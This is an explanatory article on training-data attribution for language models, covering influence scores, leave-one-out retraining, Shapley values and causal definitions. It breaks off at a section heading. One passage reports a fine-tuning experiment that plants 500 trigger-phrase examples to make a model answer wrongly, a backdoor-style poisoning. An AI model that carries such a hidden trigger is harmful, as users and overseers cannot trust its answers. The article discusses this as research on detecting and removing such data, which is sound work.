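# Influence scores and causal necessity: what attributing a language model's capabilities to its pretraining data can and cannot show

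## Capabilities, training data and the question of where a skill came from

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its skills come from training rather than hand-coding, and mostly from pretraining, the long first stage in which an algorithm adjusts the model to predict an enormous collection of text called the corpus. Training-data attribution methods assign parts of a model's behaviour to parts of its training data. Many of them give each document an influence score, an estimate of how strongly that document affects some behaviour. It is hard to establish whether a high score can show where a skill came from, though people often read it that way.

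### How a corpus becomes a model

The Olmo 3 models illustrate the scale of pretraining data. Their developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published all the data used to train them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 3.87 billion documents, which are individual texts such as web pages, academic papers and code files. Web pages supply 76% of the tokens.

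The model's parameters are the numbers that determine its output, and the larger Olmo 3 has about 32 billion of them. The loss measures how badly the current parameters predict the training text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. The training algorithm computes the gradient on a batch of text, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch.

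For the larger Olmo 3 model, each training batch holds 8 million tokens, or text from roughly 5,000 documents at the corpus's average length, and the run takes somewhat under 700,000 steps. Each step starts from the parameters that the earlier steps produced. A document therefore contributes one small term to the sum for a single step. The finished parameters contain no record of how each document changed them, which is why attribution methods are needed.

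A capability here is something a model can do, measured as performance at or above a stated level on a stated set of test items. The items usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. For example, *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) contains 38,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. In one, Jordan leans towards Tracy to tell her a secret, and the correct explanation is that he wanted nobody else to hear. The larger Olmo 3 base model gets 83.9% on a multiple-choice version of this benchmark, and it's natural to say that the model has some social reasoning.

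The benchmark is an imperfect proxy for social reasoning. A model also has to handle the multiple-choice format, and it could gain points by noticing that wrong answers sound different from right ones. To reduce that risk, Sap and colleagues took their wrong answers from people who were correctly answering a different but related question. *ZenGen* (2026), which proposes a new social benchmark, argues that many existing ones mix format, topic and target capability, so that a right answer is hard to interpret. Format also affected how Ettinger and colleagues grouped benchmarks. They put together benchmarks that rank 70 existing models similarly, assuming that such benchmarks measure similar things, and then moved a few by hand so that every group had a single format. Attributing "social reasoning" to training data therefore means attributing performance on particular items in a particular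 format, along with whatever else those items measure.

### Two questions under one name

Suppose a model says that the diameter of the moon is 3,475 kilometres, and somebody asks which documents this came from. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that researchers have used the word "attribution" for two different kinds of answer to that question.

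Corroborative attribution looks for texts that state or support a model's output. Depending on the test, the output must match a text exactly, be a valid paraphrase of it, or follow logically from it. The text need not come from the training data, and the same documents would corroborate the same sentence if another model had produced it.

Contributive attribution looks for texts that changed what the model does. Only training documents qualify, and the model is compared with a second one trained on everything except the document in question. Worledge and colleagues allow the comparison to use the two models' losses on the answer, which is the usual practice, or whether the answer's meaning changes. If the model trained without a document reworded the answer as "3,475,000 meters", its loss on the original wording might be quite different, but the document would not have contributed to the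 fact.

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a public tool for the Olmo models, is a clear case of the corroborative kind. It searches a model's full training data, some 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, for the longest spans of a response that occur there word for word. It keeps the spans made up of the least common tokens, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and sorts those documents by how similar their vocabulary is to that of the prompt and response. With a sorted index of the corpus, this takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

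In one example from Liu and colleagues, an Olmo model solves a competition problem in combinatorics, and OLMoTrace finds the calculation of "10 choose 4" as 210 verbatim in the post-training data. They present this as tracing a math capability, but they caution in their statement of limitations that users should not interpret the retrieved documents as having a causal effect on the output, or even as supporting evidence for it. The match establishes that the string was in the data, but a model that had learned to compute binomial coefficients from other pages would have produced the same string.

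Matching can also miss texts that did matter. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks, because every renamed variable breaks a matching span in two. Each of these snippets had a single source, but for a skill like arithmetic or reading a social situation, there may be no document that the output usefully resembles.

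A similarity measure can even rate a training example as helpful when its influence on a prediction is harmful. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) shows this with a simple classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. For a test image of a 7, a plain similarity measure rates every training image of a 7 as helpful, but many of the harmful training images were 7s. One of them, reproduced in the paper, looked very different from the test image to the classifier, so training on it made the classifier rate the test image as less likely to be a 7.

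Researchers mix up contributive and corroborative questions, sometimes on purpose. *TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to produce a given fact, which is a contributive question. But the benchmark it uses scores a method by whether it retrieves the training abstracts that express the same fact, which is a corroborative one. *DataDignity*, by Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, has "training data attribution" in its subtitle and studies how to find the document that best supports a response. It uses 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles so that the right source is known. An auditor may sensibly want to find that source, but finding it doesn't show what the model would have done without it.

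### Why people ask

Developers want to know where a skill came from because they choose the training data. Ettinger and colleagues chose the proportions of their corpus by training many small models on different mixes and fitting a curve that predicts benchmark performance from the mix. If developers could reliably tell which documents produce which capabilities, they could make such choices more precisely and cheaply. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists data selection among the field's main applications.

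Some people want to trace a capability to its training data so that they can remove it. If a few thousand pages taught a model how to culture a dangerous pathogen, a developer would like to find those pages and train the next model without them. The closest published attempts deal with unwanted behaviour from post-training, the shorter stages after pretraining, where the datasets are small enough for researchers to run the experiment. Goodfire, an interpretability company, ranked the examples behind a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2, filtered out the top 30,000 and ran that stage of training again. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, describes the same kind of test on a set of 25,000 examples, with random removal for comparison and the result stated in its title. A wrong attribution would be worse than none for this purpose, because the developer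 would believe that the knowledge had gone.

Worledge and colleagues discuss a scheme that pays authors according to how much their work contributed to a model's outputs. They note that the scheme would need scores that stay the same when recomputed, or the payments would be arbitrary.

The remaining motive is more scientific: to find out whether a model reasons or recites. A high benchmark score is little evidence of reasoning if the test items were in the training corpus. Researchers can check for this when the corpus is open, which is why *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) limits part of its analysis to OLMo 2. The paper tests whether a model can follow a character who believes something false, and it confirms that none of the test items occurs in OLMo 2's training data. This rules out recitation of the items but doesn't show what taught the model to answer them.

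The question is easier to answer when researchers build the corpus themselves. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text mixed with synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic included problems that required multiplication followed by addition, but none in the reverse order. Their main model still solved all 200 test problems in the reverse order, while models trained without the arithmetic solved none. The skill therefore came from the arithmetic data, even though no document in that data contained a problem of that kind. Researchers cannot reach such a definite conclusion by inspecting a corpus of billions of web pages.

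### The direct answer and its price

The obvious way to learn how a document affected a model is to retrain the model without it. The change in behaviour, averaged over the randomness of training, is the document's leave-one-out effect.

Measuring every leave-one-out effect for a corpus of one billion documents, about a quarter as many as in Olmo 3's, would take one billion training runs, plus one on the full corpus. Ettinger and colleagues put the larger Olmo 3's full training at 56 days and $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining and its two short follow-up stages took about 47 of those days, which comes to about $2.3 million by share of days. A billion repetitions would cost $2.3 quadrillion and take nearly 130 million years if run one after another on the same cluster of 1,024 GPUs. A smaller model would cost less to train, but even at one dollar per run the experiment would cost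 a billion dollars, and its results would be about the smaller model, not the larger one.

This count is also too low. Two training runs on the same corpus produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the text are random, so each document would need several runs before its tiny effect could be distinguished from the noise. Deleting one document at a time is also often the wrong experiment. If ten thousand pages teach a skill, the model will still learn it without any one of them, so each page looks irrelevant even though the pages may matter a great deal together. Testing every group of documents would take 2 to the power of one billion runs, a number with more than 300 million digits. Researchers can retrain for only a handful of groups that they have some reason to suspect, and they estimate the effects of the rest.

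Most of them use an estimate that predates language models. Deng and colleagues trace it to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad. In that field, the influence function describes how far an estimate moves when one observation gets slightly more weight. Koh and Liang applied the idea to modern machine learning in 2017. They asked what a model would predict without a given training point, called retraining for each point "prohibitively slow", and approximated the answer from derivatives of the already trained model. Later work, including *TRAK*, reduced the computation enough to use the method on larger models, and researchers moved from attributing single predictions to attributing facts and then whole capabilities. Lee and colleagues cite six studies from 2025 and 2026 that used attribution or specially mixed data to study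 reasoning in pretraining. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues studied social reasoning in the smaller Olmo 3 in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026). Chakraborty says in Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) that they wanted to find out where social reasoning comes from.

An influence score estimates how sensitive one trained model is to small changes in the weight of its training examples, near the path its own training took. The claim that a skill came from certain documents is usually about a different model, one trained from scratch without those documents, which could have learned the skill from other text. For the simplest models, the scores predict the results of such retraining well. Koh and Liang removed individual images from the training set of a digit classifier, retrained it, and found that the changes in loss were close to the predicted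 ones. Lee and colleagues found more limited agreement in language models. They scored 512-token blocks of text over short stretches of training, and within a stretch the scores did predict what happened when they removed blocks and retrained from the same starting point. But when they scored the same blocks in runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimizer (the rule for updating the model), the new rankings were almost unrelated to the old ones, with rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement. Only the kinds of text concentrated at the top and bottom of the rankings recurred. Anyone who treats a list of top-scoring documents as the origin of a capability is therefore using a ranking from one trained model to draw a conclusion about models that nobody has trained.

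## Deciding which causal claim is being made

The sentence "this data is responsible for this capability" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may not settle the others. Let D be the corpus and S the set of suspected documents. For a fixed training procedure and a behaviour measure on which higher is better, let m(X) be the model's score after training on a collection X, averaged over the randomness of training. Let c be the minimum score at which a model counts as having the capability.

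- The score is *sensitive* to S if a small change in how heavily S counts in training would change it. Multiply the loss on S by a weight w, which is 1 in ordinary training. The claim is that the slope of the score with respect to w isn't zero at w = 1.
- S *contributes* if deleting it lowers the score, so that m(D without S) is less than m(D). The difference is the removal effect.
- S is *necessary* if m(D) is at least c and m(D without S) is below c.
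- S is *sufficient*, relative to a stated base corpus R, if m(R) is below c and m(R with S) is at least c.

An influence score estimates only the slope at full weight. The removal effect can be very different, because deletion takes the weight from 1 to 0. If a model already has the whole skill when S has half its usual weight, the slope at full weight is zero, but deleting S may still destroy the skill.

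Whether a contributing set S is also necessary depends on the threshold c. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark and 74% without S. Then S is necessary if c is 75% and unnecessary if c is 70%. On a four-option test, people who hear that a model has lost a capability will probably imagine a score near 25%, the score expected from guessing, so a claim of necessity has to state c. It also has to specify the training procedure, because after deleting S a developer can replace it with other text or train for fewer steps, and these can give different scores.

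Tests of necessity and sufficiency both compare models trained with and without S. If a model trained on D has the capability and one trained on D without S lacks it, then S is necessary in D and also sufficient relative to the rest of D. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, for example, the synthetic arithmetic was necessary in the mixed corpus and sufficient when added to the web text. Sufficiency is a separate finding when S is added to a different base. Added to a smaller base, S may produce a skill that the rest of D would have produced anyway. S is then redundant in D, so removing it from the full corpus has little or no effect even though it can teach the skill.

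### Three choices behind every score

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes any influence claim by three choices, (B, P, T). B is the behaviour measure. P is the intervention on a training example, such as deleting it or giving it more weight. T is the counterfactual training process that turns the changed data into a changed model. It may be retraining, a single gradient step, or re-optimising from the finished parameters. The influence of an example is the expected difference in B between the changed model and the actual one.

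A leave-one-out effect measures the result of deleting a training example and retraining the model. A classical influence function measures the result of increasing the example's weight infinitesimally and re-optimising near the existing parameters. Li and colleagues show that even a plain similarity score measures the result of an intervention, though an odd one. The score is exactly the response of a simple output layer, on top of frozen features, to one step that raises the layer's output for the training example regardless of its label.

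They tested how much the choices matter on a logistic regression that classifies pictures of clothing, a model small enough for near-exact answers. Its training has a single best solution, so they could compute the effect of a change directly. They trained it on 20,000 images and ranked 1,000 of them by influence on each of 1,000 test images. Then they changed one component at a time and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

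| Component changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour measure | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behaviour measure | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour measure | Loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Deletion and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Deletion and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 |
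| Training process | One gradient step and re-optimisation | 0.043 |

The logit is the model's raw score for the right class, and the hard margin is that score minus the highest score of any wrong class. A tau of 0.408 means that the two rankings agree on about 70% of pairs. A tau of 0.043 means that they agree on 52%, when chance alone would give 50%. Two researchers with correct methods could therefore produce almost unrelated lists of influential images, because one asked about a single training step and the other about re-optimising. The re-optimisation figure is slightly less exact than the rest because it includes a small stabilising term. In a follow-up with a small neural network on photographs, rankings by deletion and by extra weight were also almost unrelated, with taus of −0.05 and 0.06. The reference values in that follow-up are less secure because re-optimisation finds only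 a nearby solution.

The loss and the soft margin agree perfectly because one is a strictly monotonic function of the other. Li and colleagues prove that such a transformation never changes the exact ranking for a given test item. But a capability covers many items, and the guarantee doesn't hold for averages across items. Suppose that removing document x lowers the probability of the right answer on one item from 0.9 to 0.5, while removing document y lowers it on another item from 0.02 to 0.01. The loss rises by 0.59 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so average loss ranks y above x, while average probability ranks x far above y. If the capability is answering correctly, y hardly matters, since the model was already getting that item wrong.

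The choice of B also matters in language models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 5,000 science questions, after giving 500 of them wrong answers and another 500 mismatched explanations. They then tested how well different scores identified each group, using a measure of precision on which a random ranking gets about 0.1. For the wrong answers, scores based on the answer token got between 0.64 and 0.94, while scores based on the loss over the explanation got 0.11 to 0.13. For the mismatched explanations, the explanation loss worked better. With one simple gradient method, it got 0.60, compared with 0.24 for the answer margin.

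### Two hundred documents and one skill

Even someone who makes all these choices correctly can draw the wrong conclusion from single-document effects. For example, a corpus might contain 100 documents of type A, 100 of type B, and plenty of irrelevant text. A model trained on it has a certain skill, and scores 1, if at least 50 documents of type A or at least 50 of type B remain. Otherwise it scores 0.

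Removing any one document leaves at least 99 of its type, so the score stays at 1 and all 200 leave-one-out effects are zero. Removing all of type A leaves 100 documents of type B, so type A isn't necessary. The same holds for type B. Removing both types leaves only the irrelevant text and the score falls to 0, so their union is necessary. Adding either type to the irrelevant text is sufficient for the skill, and any 50 documents of one type are enough. Destroying the skill requires removing at least 51 documents of each type, or 102 in all.

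Suppose a researcher scores these documents by their influence on a smoother measure, such as the loss on the test items, and type A happens to be worded more like the test. All the type-A documents might then outrank all the type-B documents. The researcher would report that the skill comes from type A, but the skill would remain if a developer deleted type A.

Li and colleagues found a similar threshold in another experiment. They planted 500 examples in a fine-tuning set of 5,000 to make the model answer wrongly whenever a certain context and trigger phrase occurred together, and it gave the planted wrong answer 81% of the time. They then retrained the model after removing the 500 examples that each of various methods ranked highest. When these included less than a quarter of the planted examples, the rate stayed at about 80%, with one erratic exception. When they included about half,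 the results varied widely between training runs. When they included three quarters, the rate fell to 5%, the same as removing all the planted examples. So removing a hundred of the planted examples had almost no effect, although the 500 together accounted for nearly all of the behaviour.

### Dividing the credit

Leave-one-out effects cannot divide credit among the 200 documents, because they are all zero. A standard alternative from game theory is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's joint earnings among its players. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied it to training data. Documents are added one at a time, and a new model is trained after each addition. A document's Shapley value is the change in score when it is added, averaged over all possible orders.

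If each type counts as one player, the types can be added in only two orders. Whichever type comes first produces the skill and the other adds nothing, so each type gets 1/2 on average. If each document counts as a player, the first document to bring either type's count to 50 produces the skill and gets the whole credit of 1. By symmetry, each of the 200 documents is equally likely to be that document, so each gets 1/200 on average. The 100 documents of each type again add up to 1/2.

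Ghorbani and Zou justify the Shapley value with three fairness conditions. A document that never changes the score should get no credit, interchangeable documents should get equal credit, and when a score is a sum of parts, a document's credit should be the sum of its credits for the parts. Leave-one-out effects satisfy all three conditions, although Ghorbani and Zou write that these effects violate them. Leave-one-out effects do violate a fourth condition, that the shares add up to the whole. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023) includes this condition by defining the task as dividing the utility of the entire dataset among its points. In the example, the leave-one-out effects add up to 0 and the Shapley values to 1.

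The two ways of counting players agree only because the types are the same size. If the corpus had 50 documents of type B instead of 100, type B would still be sufficient, and its authors would still get half the credit if each type counted as one player. If each document counted as a player, they would get almost none, because a type-B document would complete the skill only if all 50 type-B documents arrived before the 50th document of type A, and the chance of that is about 1 in 400 billion.

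Computing the exact Shapley value requires training a model on every possible subset of the data. The number of subsets grows exponentially, which Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) also identify as the main obstacle in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. Ghorbani and Zou approximate the value by sampling random orders of the data and adding data in each order until more of it hardly changes the score. This worked well on small datasets. When they used the values to find mislabelled examples, they had to inspect fewer examples than with leave-one-out effects, which did about as well as random inspection on two of the three models. Even if a pretraining corpus were divided into only ten large groups, computing their exact values would take 1,024 training runs.

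### But-for causes and their rivals

Necessity corresponds to the but-for test that lawyers use, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test gives a strange result when two causes are each enough by themselves, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a forest that burns down after lightning strikes it and an arsonist drops a match. If either would have been enough, neither the lightning nor the match passes the test as a cause of the fire, and types A and B fail it in the same way.

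*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) proposes a weaker relation. Experts can blame a house fire on a short-circuit even though the fire also needed flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, and even though the house could have caught fire in other ways. The short-circuit was an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition, or an INUS condition. Every document in the A/B corpus is an INUS condition of the skill. It is enough together with 49 others of its type, the 49 are not enough without it, and a different set of 50 would also have produced the skill. This relation probably describes ordinary training documents well, but it holds equally for all 200 documents in the corpus, so it gives no reason to single out any of them.

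For a claim that one particular thing caused another, Mackie usually also required that no other sufficient condition was present. Type B was present, so "type A caused the skill" fails this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) states his theory without it. The entry also describes a related test from legal theory, due to Wright, which requires only that a cause be a necessary element of some sufficient set of conditions that actually existed. Types A and B both pass that test. People who disagree about whether type A caused the skill may therefore agree about every training run and differ only in what they mean by "caused."

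Mackie also observed that people ask causal questions against an assumed background, which he called the causal field. Asking what causes influenza among people exposed to the virus is different from asking what causes it among people in general. Similarly, someone who asks which data gave a model its social reasoning normally assumes that the model can read English. Deleting all the English text would destroy the skill, but it would not answer the question. A claim about training data can specify its causal field by stating a base corpus.

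Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definitions apply the but-for test under altered circumstances. In the original version, one may imagine that type B is absent. Deleting type A then removes the skill, so type A is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is type B. Halpern's 2015 revision only allows one to hold other things as they actually were. Type B was present, so type A alone is not a cause. Deleting both types removes the skill, but deleting either one alone doesn't, so the cause is the pair, and each type is part of it. In this example, the revised definition picks out the smallest necessary sets.

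On these accounts, what counts as a cause also depends on how one describes the situation. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, evaluate every causal claim relative to a particular model of the world, and *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) concludes that judgments about actual causes are subjective for this reason. For example, if the variables are documents instead of types, the smallest cause in the A/B corpus becomes a set of 102 documents.

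In Halpern's other main example, which bears more directly on influence scores, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, but most people still say that Suzy broke it. Halpern's revision gives this answer because it allows one to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. Training could work the same way. Suppose that a model sees all the type-A documents early and learns the skill from them. By the time the type-B documents arrive, their loss is already low, so their gradients are small and barely change the parameters. A score summed over the actual training run would favour type A, correctly reflecting how this model learned the skill. This is the most favourable causal reading of a high influence score, but it doesn't help someone who plans to delete the type-A documents, because a model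 trained without them would learn the skill from type B.

Training is random, so the but-for test has to be probabilistic. Pearl's probability of necessity is the chance that a model which trained on S and has the capability would have lacked it without S. Nobody can repeat the same run on different data, so retraining gives only a range for this probability. Suppose 90% of runs with S produce the capability and 18% of runs without S do. Of every 100 runs with S, 90 succeed, and at most 18 of those would have succeeded without S, so the probability is at least 72/90, or 0.80. It is at most 82/90, or 0.91, because only 82 of every 100 runs fail without S. In the A/B corpus, the probability of necessity is 0 for either type alone and 1 for the two together.

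### Credit, filtering and explanation

Necessity is a bad basis for paying authors. In the A/B corpus, the owners of both types would get nothing, although the developer needed at least one type. Jia and colleagues proposed the Shapley value for sharing profits among data contributors with this kind of problem in mind, and it is the better choice when there is a fixed sum to divide. But owners can increase their shares by duplicating data. If the owner of type A adds a copy of those documents under another name, there are three sufficient sets, each gets 1/3, and the owner's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the model learns nothing new.

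Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* instead defines a degree of responsibility. In its example, a voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other changes needed to make the voter's choice decisive. In an 11–0 election, five other votes have to switch, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the A/B corpus, 101 other documents must be removed before a given document becomes decisive, so its degree is 1/102. The 200 degrees add up to nearly 2, so they can't serve as shares of a payment, but each one measures how far a document was from being indispensable.

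For safety filtering, the relevant claim is that the removed set is necessary, with c set low enough that a model below it is harmless. Shares of credit are misleading here, because deleting type A would remove none of the danger even though its share is 1/2. A developer also has to find the substitutes, including documents that rank low because others already supplied the same training. Even then, deleting the bare minimum is risky. If a filter leaves 49 documents of each type, the model lacks the skill, but a user who later trains it on one more document may bring it back. The remaining data should therefore leave the model below c and also be far from sufficient to produce the skill.

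A scientist who wants to explain a skill needs more than any of these numbers. For the A/B corpus, the scientist needs to know that either kind of text teaches the skill, that about 50 documents are enough, and that the two kinds can replace each other. Learning this requires measuring sufficiency on several bases and the effects of removing groups separately and together. Tracing a behaviour to the right kind of source is not enough either. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studies models for tabular data that learned from synthetic tasks, which lets researchers check each task's source. It shows that a method can be good at retrieving tasks from the right source and still miss the tasks whose removal affects learning most.

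## Computing influence scores and knowing what they estimate

In the classical setting for influence functions, the model's parameters minimise the average loss on the training examples. The influence function gives the rate at which these parameters, and therefore the model's behaviour, change as one example's weight in that average increases.

### The influence formula

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on a training example z when the parameters are θ, and let R(θ) be the average loss on all n examples. Giving z a small extra weight ε changes the training objective from R(θ) to R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the minimum moves by some amount Δ. Koh and Liang give the standard derivation of Δ:

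1. The gradient of an objective is zero at its minimum. So ∇R(θ) = 0 before the change, and ∇R(θ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ + Δ) = 0 after it.
2. If Δ is small, ∇R(θ + Δ) is approximately HΔ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which gives the rate at which each component of the gradient changes as each parameter changes.
3. The gradient of the loss on z also changes a little as the parameters move. But this correction is proportional to Δ and has a factor of ε in front of it, so one can drop it and use g, the gradient at the original parameters.
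4. This leaves HΔ + εg = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹g.

A behaviour measure f then changes by about q · Δ, where q is the gradient of f, or query gradient. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

influence = −q · H⁻¹g

Deleting z takes away its weight of 1/n, so ε is −1/n and the predicted change in f is (1/n) q · H⁻¹g.

The example gradient g is the push that z exerts on the parameters. It tends to be large for examples that the model predicts badly, so a document full of relevant text can get a low score because the model already predicts it well. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the resistance of the other training examples, because a parameter hardly moves if moving it would sharply raise their loss. The query gradient converts the change in the parameters into a change in behaviour.

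The query gradient exists only if f is smooth, which rules out accuracy. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every answer the same, so the gradient of accuracy is zero almost everywhere. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) needed a smooth alternative to find the sentences from which a model learns grammar. They tested the model on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and used the loss −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and the margin m is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the other. The gradient of this loss weights each pair by σ(−m), which is 0.95 for a pair that the model gets wrong by a margin of 3 and 0.05 for one that it gets right by the same margin. Their scores therefore mostly reflect the pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right.

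### Five numbers and their mean

The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 form a dataset small enough to check by hand. The model is a single parameter θ, and its loss on a number z is ½(z − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ = 4. The gradient for z is θ − z, and the Hessian is 1.

If the behaviour measure is θ itself, then q = 1. The influence of 10 is −1 × 1 × (4 − 10) = 6, so the formula predicts that removing it will shift the mean by −6/5 = −1.2. The exact shift is −1.5, because the mean of the remaining values, 1, 2, 3 and 4, is 2.5.

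The difference comes from the correction dropped in step 3. Removing the data point 10 also removes a fifth of the curvature, which falls from 1 to 0.8, so the exact shift is −1.2/0.8 = −1.5. In this example, the exact shift is always the estimate multiplied by n/(n − k), where k is the number of data points removed. The correction is negligible when one document in a billion is removed, but it doubles the estimate when half the corpus is removed.

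The influence of 4 is zero because 4 equals the mean, and removing only 4 does leave the mean unchanged. The estimates for removing 4 and 10 therefore still sum to −1.2. But the mean of the remaining 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the exact shift is −2. Once 10 is removed, the mean is 2.5 and 4 is above it, so removing 4 as well lowers the mean by another 0.5. Single-example scores miss this effect because the formula computes each one with all the other data in place.

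A curved behaviour measure adds another error. Suppose the query is the loss on a test value of 2. The loss starts at ½(2 − 4)² = 2, and its gradient is 4 − 2 = 2. The influence of 10 is −2 × 1 × (−6) = 12, so the formula predicts that removing 10 will change the loss by −2.4, to −0.4. A squared distance cannot be negative, and the actual loss after removal is 0.125. The estimate gets the sign of the change right but shouldn't be read as a forecast of the new loss.

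Readers have to check each paper's sign convention, because the documents with the most positive scores can be the most helpful in one paper and the most harmful in another. In our example f is a loss, as in Koh and Liang, so the positive influence of 12 means that extra weight on 10 makes the prediction worse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses the log-probability of a chosen completion as f, so a positive influence marks text that supports the completion. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) puts a minus sign in front of the loss derivative, so its positive scores also mark helpful examples. Defining scores by removal instead of added weight reverses the sign again.

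### How neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that this minimum is unique, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that the change is small. The first three assumptions hold for the mean and for logistic regression with a standard penalty on large parameters. They generally fail for large neural networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says the original formula performs poorly in practice.

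Large networks have many equally good solutions. A simple case is a model that estimates the mean as the sum of two parameters, a + b. Then a = 4 and b = 0 fit the five numbers as well as a = 1 and b = 3 do. If a rises by the same amount as b falls, the loss doesn't change, so the curvature in that direction is zero and H has no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting. At such a point the gradient of R isn't zero, and R may curve downwards in some directions.

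Even if the Hessian had an inverse, nobody could compute it directly, because the Hessian of a model with 32 billion parameters, like the larger Olmo 3, has about 10²¹ entries. Deleting one web page is a small change to the training data, but deleting every page on a subject may not be.

Researchers usually fix the formula by first replacing H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters near their trained values. For the usual losses, G has no negative curvature, but it can have zero curvature in some directions, so they also add a damping constant λ to the curvature in every direction to make the matrix invertible. The formula becomes −q · (G + λI)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix.

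### What the repaired formula estimates

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the repaired formula is about. They call it the proximal Bregman response function. Suppose that training has produced parameters θₛ, whether or not it had finished. The response to a change in the weight of z is the new set of parameters that minimises the sum of three terms:

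- the average difference between the new outputs on the training data and the outputs of the trained model, measured by a quantity called the Bregman divergence
- the loss on z multiplied by the change in its weight
- λ/2 times the squared distance between the new parameters and θₛ.

The Bregman divergence is the loss at the new output minus a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old output. For a language model, the first term amounts to training on the same text with the trained model's own probabilities as targets instead of the actual next tokens. The trained model already matches its own outputs, so it is the optimum when the weight of z doesn't change. The repaired formula is the exact rate of change of this response. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes it as the exact influence on a different object, not as an approximation.

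The five numbers illustrate two of the ways the response differs from leave-one-out retraining. Suppose that training starts at θ = 0, moves half the remaining distance to the mean at each step, and stops after two steps, at θ = 3. The formula gives −(10 − 3)/5, or −1.4, as the effect of removing 10. But resuming training without 10 and letting it finish gives 2.5, which is only 0.5 lower than 3. The two figures differ mainly because finishing the training would have raised the estimate by 1 even with 10 included. Bae and colleagues call this the non-convergence gap and say that the influence estimate is arguably more useful here, since the effect of extra training is a nuisance.

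Damping causes another gap, the proximity gap. With λ = 1, the predicted shift for the fully trained mean shrinks from −1.2 to −0.6, because damping adds a penalty for moving that is as strong as the resistance from the data. The remaining gap, the warm-start gap, exists only when there are several solutions, because retraining from fresh parameters can then end at a different solution from the one the formula started from.

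Bae and colleagues measured these gaps, along with the errors from the straight-line approximation and the approximate inversion of the matrix, in small networks trained on tables, images and text. The three gaps accounted for most of the disagreement with retraining. In one digit classifier, the estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the proximal Bregman response and −0.55 with retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind.

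Answering the different question may work just as well for finding mislabelled examples, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether a capability needed certain documents. The first term of the response keeps the new model's outputs close to those of a model that already has the capability, so the response doesn't cover what a model trained from scratch without the documents would have learned. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss important changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network. Claims about capabilities also tend to involve large groups of documents, and Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line error grew sharply as they removed more examples.

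### Methods for large models

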